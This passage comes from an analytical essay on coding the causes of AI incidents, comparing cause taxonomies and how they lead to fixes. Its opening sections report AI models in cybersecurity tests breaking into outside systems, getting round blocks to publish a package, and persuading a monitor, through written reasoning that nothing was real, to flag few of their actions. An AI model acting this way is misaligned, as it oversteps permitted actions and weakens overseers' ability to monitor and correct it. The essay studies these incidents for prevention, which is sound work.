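| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into other parties' systems after failing to abort its task | Treated the machines it found as part of the exercise |

Mythos 5 went furthest. It needed an email address to register with PyPI, and most email providers required a phone number. It tried and failed to find money for one, then eventually found a free email provider that PyPI had not blocked. Early in the run, it reasoned that publishing such a package on the real internet would be wrong. It then decided that the internet was staged, partly because the systems showed the year as 2026.

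Anthropic's diagnosis changed within six weeks. In July it judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that they were in a simulation. From that account, a coder would have entered a configuration error. On 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) added two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. On 9 September, Anthropic called the configuration error the proximate cause and the models' misaligned behaviour a second failure. It also said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude had said.

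The new evidence came largely from reruns, in which Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 at chosen points in the original run and edited what it could see. Stronger signs that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic also tried other models at the point where Mythos 5 had committed to its plan. Mythos 5 held back in about 23 percent of reruns, and the newer Opus 5 did so in all of them.

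A configuration code can't explain that difference, because the connection was equally open in every rerun. The comparison is limited, because each of these reruns covered only a single step after another model's work, and because Opus 5 almost never held back at a similar point in the internal research model's run. However, a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute supports the same conclusion. The institute gave Mythos 5 internet access on purpose, and the model still took unauthorized actions. No connection was misconfigured, so a coder with only a configuration code would have had nothing to enter.

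An alignment code alone would be just as incomplete. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the machines had been isolated as planned. Retraining the model would have left the machines online for the next model, which might not be safe enough. In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs, compared with 31 percent for Opus 5 and 33 percent for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic warns that the simulation actively provokes bad behaviour, and the models that took such actions correctly said that their surroundings were fake, but even the two lower rates are too high to justify leaving the machines online.

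In the triad, the alignment code is specification, which fits in the strict sense because the models pursued the flag in ways their testers did not want. Robustness is defensible too, since Anthropic had never tested a model on an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. Assurance fits in the loose sense, because both companies could have watched the runs and did not. It also fits in the strict sense of "could not", at least for one monitor and one model. When Anthropic later tried one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 run, the monitor flagged only about 1 percent of the actions, because it accepted the model's written reasoning that nothing was real. Without that reasoning, it flagged about half.

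A coder could therefore enter all three categories and still have no code for the open connection, because the connection lay outside the AI system and the CSETv0 field covers only factors within the system.

Coding both incidents as specification also obscures a difference that affects the repair. Opus 4.7 knew its target was real and hardly ever questioned whether it had permission to attack. When Anthropic added clues that it lacked permission, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often, so a clear statement of the limits might have prevented that incident. Mythos 5 misread the evidence about its surroundings, and a better prompt would be less certain to help. Under DeepMind's current division of risks, a coder would also have to decide whether Mythos 5 caused harm knowingly (misalignment) or unknowingly (a mistake). Anthropic's examination of the model's internal activity gave only weak evidence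 on that point.

Configuration error comes first among the software codes, but the prompt was also faulty. IBM's scheme records whether something was missing or incorrect, and both apply here because the prompt left out which systems the model could attack and wrongly stated that there was no internet access. Anthropic now advises testers to list what is in and out of scope and to tell the model not to use the internet, instead of telling it that there is none.

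The organizational codes cover both causes. Neither company checked the connection before the tests or watched the runs live. Anthropic had spent the spring strengthening its own security, and admits that this work overlooked evaluations, especially those run with outside partners. That gap helps explain why the connection was open.

The other decision concerns the training of Mythos 5, which Anthropic made in two versions. One practised on tasks that were impossible for a legitimate reason, where it could earn a reward only by accepting failure. The other was trained without them. It did slightly worse in alignment tests, but employees found it much more usable, and Anthropic released it. The company now calls leaving the tasks out a mistake. In a later experiment, a version trained on more tasks of this kind averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better,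 compared with 4.1 for the released model. The decision can explain only part of one incident, since the other three involved different models and Anthropic found no single root cause for the biased reasoning.

The announced fixes fall into similar groups. For the configuration code, the fix is sealed environments that testers verify before each run. For specification, the fixes are more alignment training and new pre-release tests, one of which reproduces the misconfigured exercise. For assurance, the fix is monitors that block an escape attempt as it happens. For the organizational code, the fix is a set of rules that outside testers must now accept before they receive a model without its usual safeguards.

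A coder who can record only one cause could easily miss either the misconfiguration or the alignment failure, and the choice might depend on which news report they read. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* says that the cause was not a model deciding to break out, and then quotes Anthropic on the misconfiguration. TechSpot opens with Anthropic's admission that its models are not perfectly aligned. Ranganathan and colleagues' rule of taking the first cause in the summary would not help much, because it would give "configuration" for the September assessment, although Anthropic wrote that assessment mainly to explain the alignment failure.

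### The codes side by side

Each cell gives a code, followed by an announced fix that the code leads to. Claude Code has three rows because its three changes had different causes.

| Incident | Triad | Software engineering | Organizational |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok, May 2025 | Specification (broad): none | Prompt edit: publish the prompts | Staff could bypass review: enforce review |
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Specification (strict): change how training uses feedback | Model release: restore the old version | Release despite testers' doubts: let behaviour problems block a release |
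| Claude Code, lower default | None | Configuration error: restore the higher default | Speed chosen over quality: longer trials and gradual releases |
| Claude Code, deleted reasoning | Specification (broad) or robustness: none | Integration fault: correct the bug and show reviewers more code | Staff used a different build: move more staff to the public one |
| Claude Code, word limit | Specification (strict): withdraw the line | Prompt edit: withdraw the line and test each prompt change | Tests too narrow: run a broader set |
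| Claude's cybersecurity tests, 2026 | Specification (strict), robustness and assurance: alignment training, new tests and live monitoring | Configuration error and faulty prompt: verify isolation and state the scope | Unchecked partner environment and omitted training tasks: rules for partners and more alignment training |

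## Whether a cause code helps prevent recurrence

A company can announce a fix and still have the same kind of failure again. In May 2025, xAI promised tighter control over changes to Grok's prompt, but in July a software update brought obsolete instructions back into use. A cause code can help people choose the right fix and check whether the failures stop, but preventing a repeat also requires someone to carry out the fix.

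### What a useful code has to do

A cause code helps people choose a fix only if it separates incidents that need different fixes. "Assurance", read loosely, does not do this for the Tempe crash. Where the boundaries between codes lie matters more than how many codes there are. Chillarege and colleagues would let a team merge two classes of defect if both trace back to the same stage of development and nobody wants the extra detail. An AI company could apply the same rule to fixes. For example, it might use one code for expired passwords and expired secret keys, because automatic renewal solves both, but separate codes for prompt edits that bypassed review and prompt edits that passed an inadequate test, which need different fixes.

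The code must also name something that a responsible person can change. In incident 72, Facebook could have improved the translation, while the police could have asked an Arabic speaker to check it. One incident may therefore need a different code for each organization that could have prevented it.

To check whether a fix worked, people have to compare the number of incidents with the same code before and after it. The comparison is misleading if coders change how they read the definition, or if many more people start using the system. Chen and colleagues report that incidents in Microsoft's generative AI services rose nearly tenfold between the GPT-3.5 period and the release of GPT-4, an increase they attribute to millions of new users. If incidents with one code only doubled over that period, they may have become rarer per request. The AIID records incidents but not how often people use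 the systems, so people can't calculate this rate from its data.

Sidhu and colleagues raise two further problems with counting. First, there is no settled rule for whether a recurring failure counts as one incident or several, and that choice determines whether a database can show recurrence at all. Second, most incidents would now fall under "other" in a list of AI methods that predates the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

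### Guessing the fix from the code

A code can be accurate and still not help in choosing a fix. For example, suppose a company has sorted its 100 incidents under two coarse codes.

| Fix that would prevent a repeat | Code A | Code B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining the model | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Configuration rollback | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Release review | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| New monitor | 10 | 10 | 20 |
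| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

An engineer who sees only the code has to guess the fix. For code A the best guess is retraining, which is right 30 times. For code B any guess is right 10 times, which makes 40 correct guesses in all. An engineer who ignored the codes and always recommended retraining would also be right 40 times. The codes do carry some information, since half the incidents under code A need retraining and only a quarter of those under code B do, but not enough to change what the engineer should recommend.

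Now suppose the company uses four codes, one for each fix, and each code matches its fix 80 percent of the time. The engineer then chooses the right fix for 80 of every 100 incidents.

A short list of codes can also do better than no list if it separates incidents that need different fixes. Two codes that separated the 40 retraining incidents from the other 60 would give 40 + 20 = 60 correct guesses. A longer list can fail if the evidence is poor. If coders working from news reports matched the four codes to the right fix only 40 percent of the time, the engineer would be back to 40 correct guesses.

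The example only illustrates the arithmetic. To estimate how well the triad performs, a researcher would need real incidents with both a code and a fix that demonstrably worked, and such data are scarce.

### Software teams that acted on their codes

Orthogonal Defect Classification has been used the longest, but the results described here do not compare projects that used its codes with similar projects that did not. The main pilot in the 1992 paper was retrospective. In an earlier pilot, the researchers took a few attempts to arrive at their first set of defect types, which they found explained what had gone wrong in that pilot. Codes that researchers adjust until they explain a known failure may not explain the next one as well.

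According to Messmore's *Process Metamorphosis in IBM SSD-SSD*, IBM's storage division later used the method on 35 projects. Teams used the codes to set targets. For example, to halve the number of checking defects that reached testing, a team would review the error-recovery code separately and reuse an earlier plan for deliberately introducing errors. To halve the defects in code brought over from elsewhere, a team would add a review and ask the original author for documentation first. A useful code should make such targets possible, where each includes a class of defect, an action and a number to check afterwards. But Messmore does not report whether the teams met their targets.

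In Messmore's most encouraging example, a team found weaknesses in its design, especially in error recovery, and the defect codes confirmed them. The team extended its own testing, and later formal tests found very few defects. However, the team had also dropped one troubled part of the product from the release, which may explain some of the improvement. The account also comes from a supporter of quality programmes, since Messmore's job included persuading programmers to adopt them.

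Chillarege's *Case Studies* lists further examples, including a mature product whose team wanted customers to report fewer defects. It also describes a training exercise that simulates how the end product would change if a team improved particular skills. Such a simulation can help a team choose between fixes, but its result depends on an assumed link between cause and effect, so it can't confirm that link.

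The most informative numbers come from a company that makes web-based systems for government, finance and healthcare. *Learning from Past Mistakes* (Goruslu, 2026) describes how engineers and a language model traced 374 of the company's defects to the human errors behind them. Developers then received private messages about the type of error they made most often. One message described a tendency to assume that a database contained certain records when it sometimes did not, and suggested checking such assumptions explicitly, which a developer can start doing the same day.

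Goruslu compared the work of 19 developers in the three months before the messages began and the three months after.

| Average defects per task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All types | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| Types the messages had named | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| All other types | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The last row, calculated by subtraction, shows that the whole improvement came from the types of error that the messages had named. If the systems had simply matured, or testers had become less thorough, other defects would probably have become rarer too. The other defects therefore serve as a rough comparison, although the study had no control group of developers. Sixteen of the 19 developers improved, so the average does not depend on a few large changes.

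Chance could still explain part of the pattern. Each message was about the most common error in a developer's recent work. Some of those errors will have been common only through bad luck and would have become rarer in the next three months without any message. At about the same time, the company also introduced more focused reviews aimed at the same errors, and the staff Goruslu interviewed credited both the reviews and the messages. A future study could separate these effects by randomly choosing which of each developer's two most common errors to mention.

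Chillarege and colleagues rejected codes like those in this study as opinions. For 68 percent of the defects, the engineer who made the repair had picked the origin from a list. A manager who recoded 55 defects without seeing the original codes chose the same origin for 80 percent of them, so these opinions were at least fairly consistent. Goruslu's result is a reason to take such judgements more seriously than the 1992 paper did, at least when the person judging has just repaired the fault. But the study covered ordinary software defects, and an AI incident may involve a model whose behaviour no single developer wrote.

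### Ending an outage and preventing the next one

There is less evidence for AI services. Ranganathan and colleagues say their four categories guided several repairs at Microsoft, and they give before-and-after figures for one repair. After engineers changed how the service kept connections active during long requests, the share of one customer's requests that timed out fell from 2.72 percent in February 2025 to 0.47 percent in March.

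They checked that no other repair or added capacity overlapped with the change, which makes a coincidence less likely. They also say other customers who received the change saw similar improvements. But they chose this customer as an illustration and give no figures for customers without the change. If the engineers introduced the change gradually, the customers still waiting for it would have made a good comparison group.

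The figures also measure failed requests, not incidents. From April to June, after the change for that customer, timeouts were still the most common problem among inference engine incidents. The change may well have prevented other timeout incidents, but Ranganathan and colleagues do not say how many there were before it.

The four categories also may not have contributed much. Most cases where engineers added capacity, rerouted traffic or restarted machines fall under "inference engine", so an engineer who knew only the category would not know which of these to try. The narrower description, a timeout during a long request, led to the repair. For another cause, faulty machines, the main benefit listed is faster recovery, which shortens the next incident but does not prevent it.

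The same distinction explains a figure from Chen and colleagues that could be mistaken for evidence against cause codes. Code bugs caused 21.5 percent of the severe incidents they studied, but engineers ended only 7.6 percent of all the severe incidents by changing code. Even if every one of those changes addressed a code bug, about two-thirds of the incidents caused by bugs ended in some other way. Chen and colleagues conclude that a root cause is not tied to one type of fix.

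This is true of the action that ends an incident, which engineers choose for its speed. In one case, the program for adapting models had become incompatible with the program for running them, and engineers went back to an older version of the second program for users in certain regions. The service worked again, but the incompatibility would return the next time someone installed the newer version. To prevent that, someone had to make the two programs compatible, and the cause code "bug" would have led them to look for a fault in the software.

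Chen and colleagues classify how engineers ended each incident, but not whether anyone later corrected the code. Their figures would be evidence against cause codes only if such corrections were no more common after incidents coded as bugs than after others, or if the corrections made no difference to how often the bugs recurred. *Robot Orthogonal Defect Classification*, a paper on mobile robots, describes defects that get no such follow-up. Developers fix them quickly and then forget them, and the defects recur because nobody properly recorded the cause.

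Public databases are even less informative about lasting fixes. For *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) gathered 9,705 entries, each represented by one news article, from the AIID and two similar collections. They used a language model to classify the reported responses into categories that include restrictions on a system, lawsuits, compensation and denial. They warn that a reported response may be only a promise, and that their data do not show whether anyone kept it or whether it prevented a recurrence.

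A researcher could link cause codes to companies' responses and then look for later incidents involving the same system. If incidents coded as "prompt edit" recurred less often after the company introduced a review than after it only apologized, the code would have proved useful. But a lack of later news stories would be weak evidence that the failures had stopped, because journalists may have lost interest.

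### From cause to action in hospitals

The Eindhoven model links cause codes to fixes as part of its scheme. The safety researcher Tjerk van der Schaaf developed it for the chemical industry, and hospitals later adopted a medical version. The model classifies causes as technical, organizational or human. It further divides human errors by whether the person was acting routinely, following familiar rules or working out an unfamiliar problem.

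A matrix then pairs causes with actions. A faulty device is paired with a change to the equipment, and a missing procedure with a new procedure. Someone who applied the wrong rule may need training, but someone who slipped during a routine action probably does not, so slips are paired with equipment changes that make them less likely. For example, if a nurse who knows two drugs well picks up the wrong one because the bottles look alike, different bottles are likely to help more than a course on the drugs.

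The matrix's recommendations are derived from a theory of human error, not from a comparison of hospitals that followed them with hospitals that did not, so there is no proof here that the recommended actions reduce harm. But the matrix explicitly links each code to the fix expected to work, so a hospital can test that link by counting wrong-bottle errors before and after the new bottles arrive.

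Anyone designing codes for AI incidents could draw up the same kind of matrix. "Expired secret key" would have a mark under automatic renewal and perhaps one under monitoring. "Specification", in its broad sense, would need a mark in nearly every column, including retraining, a new prompt, a different filter, a corrected formula and withdrawal of the product, so it would not help anyone choose among them.

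The row for the OECD's answer "human error" would also have many entries. Training would probably help an operator who lacked skill. For a wrong setting, an analyst using the Eindhoven approach would ask whether the operator misunderstood the rule or merely clicked on the wrong line, and would recommend training only for the misunderstanding.

### The best case for the triad

The triad is more useful for planning research. Someone deciding what a laboratory should study next does not need to know how to repair each incident. If many incidents involved strict specification failures, in which a system did well at a goal that was itself wrong, that would be a reason to study how developers set goals, even if engineers had ended each incident with a different quick repair. That research could prevent failures in future systems, which correcting a setting in an old system cannot do.

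To help prevent recurrence, the coder has to use the strict definition. Under the broad definition, a mistranslated greeting and a miscalculated care allowance would count as reasons for more research on goals, even though better goals might not have prevented either. More research is also unlikely to help where a company failed to use a known method.

The triad can also cover behaviour that engineering codes leave out, such as Claude Mythos 5's unauthorized actions in a test where no setting was wrong. None of IBM's eight defect types clearly fits a change to what a model has learned, so an investigator with only those types might record the nearest faulty setting and leave the model unchanged.

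Developers can test some repairs to a model's behaviour unusually well, because they can put several versions of the model in the same situation. Anthropic did this after its cybersecurity incidents, and a version with additional training showed less biased reasoning than the released one. None of the software studies above provides this kind of comparison. However, a model that behaves better in an experiment may still fail in use. The method also applies beyond alignment problems, since Uber and Volvo replayed the Tempe crash with different software.

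These advantages mostly go to the companies that train models. A hospital that licenses a model cannot change its training, so it cannot repair a fault coded "specification", though it could pass the code on to the supplier. The hospital could restrict what the model does, require a doctor's approval or buy another product, but to choose among these it would need codes for its own decisions.

### Investigators find what they look for

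The triad, software codes and safety science share a problem: the list of causes influences what investigators see. *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find* (Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel, 2009) examined eight manuals for accident investigators and concluded that the causes an investigation finds reflect its manual's assumptions about how accidents happen. People then typically try to fix those causes.

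Percentages from different studies are harder to interpret because they depend on what each coding scheme looks for. Goruslu's scheme looks for the human error behind each defect, so human errors unsurprisingly dominate the results. If a developer skipped a check because a manager had set an impossible deadline, someone coding for the developer's error could record the skipped check but not the deadline. Google's list has categories for poor process and planning, and Google attributed many outages to them. Ranganathan and colleagues' list has no category for management decisions, so their totals could not include any.

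Adding a code also makes totals harder to compare over time. If a company adds "prompt edit" to its form, the recorded number of prompt edits will rise from zero, although employees may have been changing prompts for years. Someone comparing the totals could wrongly conclude that the danger is new.

In a later study, *What You Find Is Not Always What You Fix* (2010), Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel interviewed 22 accident investigators in Sweden. They found that many investigations stopped at causes that already had an available remedy. This is a problem for the requirement that a code name something a responsible person can change. The requirement keeps investigators away from causes nobody can act on, such as the existence of dialects, but it may also lead them to overlook a cause that a regulator or a new research programme could eventually address.

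Lists still have uses. An investigator without a list also has assumptions, and readers cannot see them. A list can also prompt people to look at something they would have missed, as an empty category did when IBM's reviewers recorded no interface defects. A company should therefore choose its categories deliberately, leave room for causes that fit none of them, and occasionally have someone investigate an incident without the form.

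### Several fields on one form

Sidhu and colleagues point out that a database can use several taxonomies at once to answer different questions. The triad could therefore be one field on a form that also records the trigger, the technical cause and any organizational decision. The form should also have separate fields for the action that ended the incident and the lasting fix, because these often differ.

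The table shows how such a form might look for an invented incident. A pharmacy's chatbot recommends an adult dose of a medicine for a child after an employee edited its prompt to shorten the answers.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Prompt edit asking for shorter answers |
| Technical cause | Missing check: the program could give a dose without knowing the patient's age |
| Model behaviour | Specification: the model kept its answer short by leaving out the question about age |
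| Organizational decision | A manager allowed small prompt edits to go live without tests |
| Evidence | Edit history and chat logs; all causes "known" |
| Action that ended the incident | Staff restored the old prompt |
| Lasting fix and person responsible | Lead programmer makes age a required entry; product manager has every prompt edit tested |
| Check | Doses given without an age, per 10,000 questions about doses, three months before and after |

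If the form had only the triad field, the pharmacy might ask its supplier for a better model and wait. With only the trigger field, it might restore the old prompt and do nothing more. The technical and organizational fields lead to repairs the pharmacy can make itself, while the model's developer can still use the model behaviour entry.

An editor working from a news story could complete only part of this form, so each cause field should allow both "none", for when the model's behaviour played no part, and "unknown", for when nobody has examined the model. GMF's labels "known" and "potential" would also be useful here. One incident can appear in every field, so adding totals from different fields could count it more than once.

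The main objection is the extra work. The AIID already hosts several taxonomies, and Sidhu and colleagues note that nobody has applied any of them to the whole database. Additional fields might also be left blank. At IBM, Messmore found that teams accepted the codes more readily when each project could decide which were compulsory and for which defects. A company could do the same by requiring the trigger and the lasting fix for every serious incident, and the triad field only when a model's output contributed to the harm.

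The fields would also need examples that the coders recognize. Messmore reports that some programmers thought the code "usability" meant that a product worked at all, rather than that it was easy to use, and that IBM wrote guides to correct this. "Assurance" would need similar guides because it has another meaning in transport safety.

The check is probably the most urgent of these fields. To fill it in, the pharmacy would need only a count of doses and a date. After a year of entries, the pharmacy could see which codes had led to fixes that worked.
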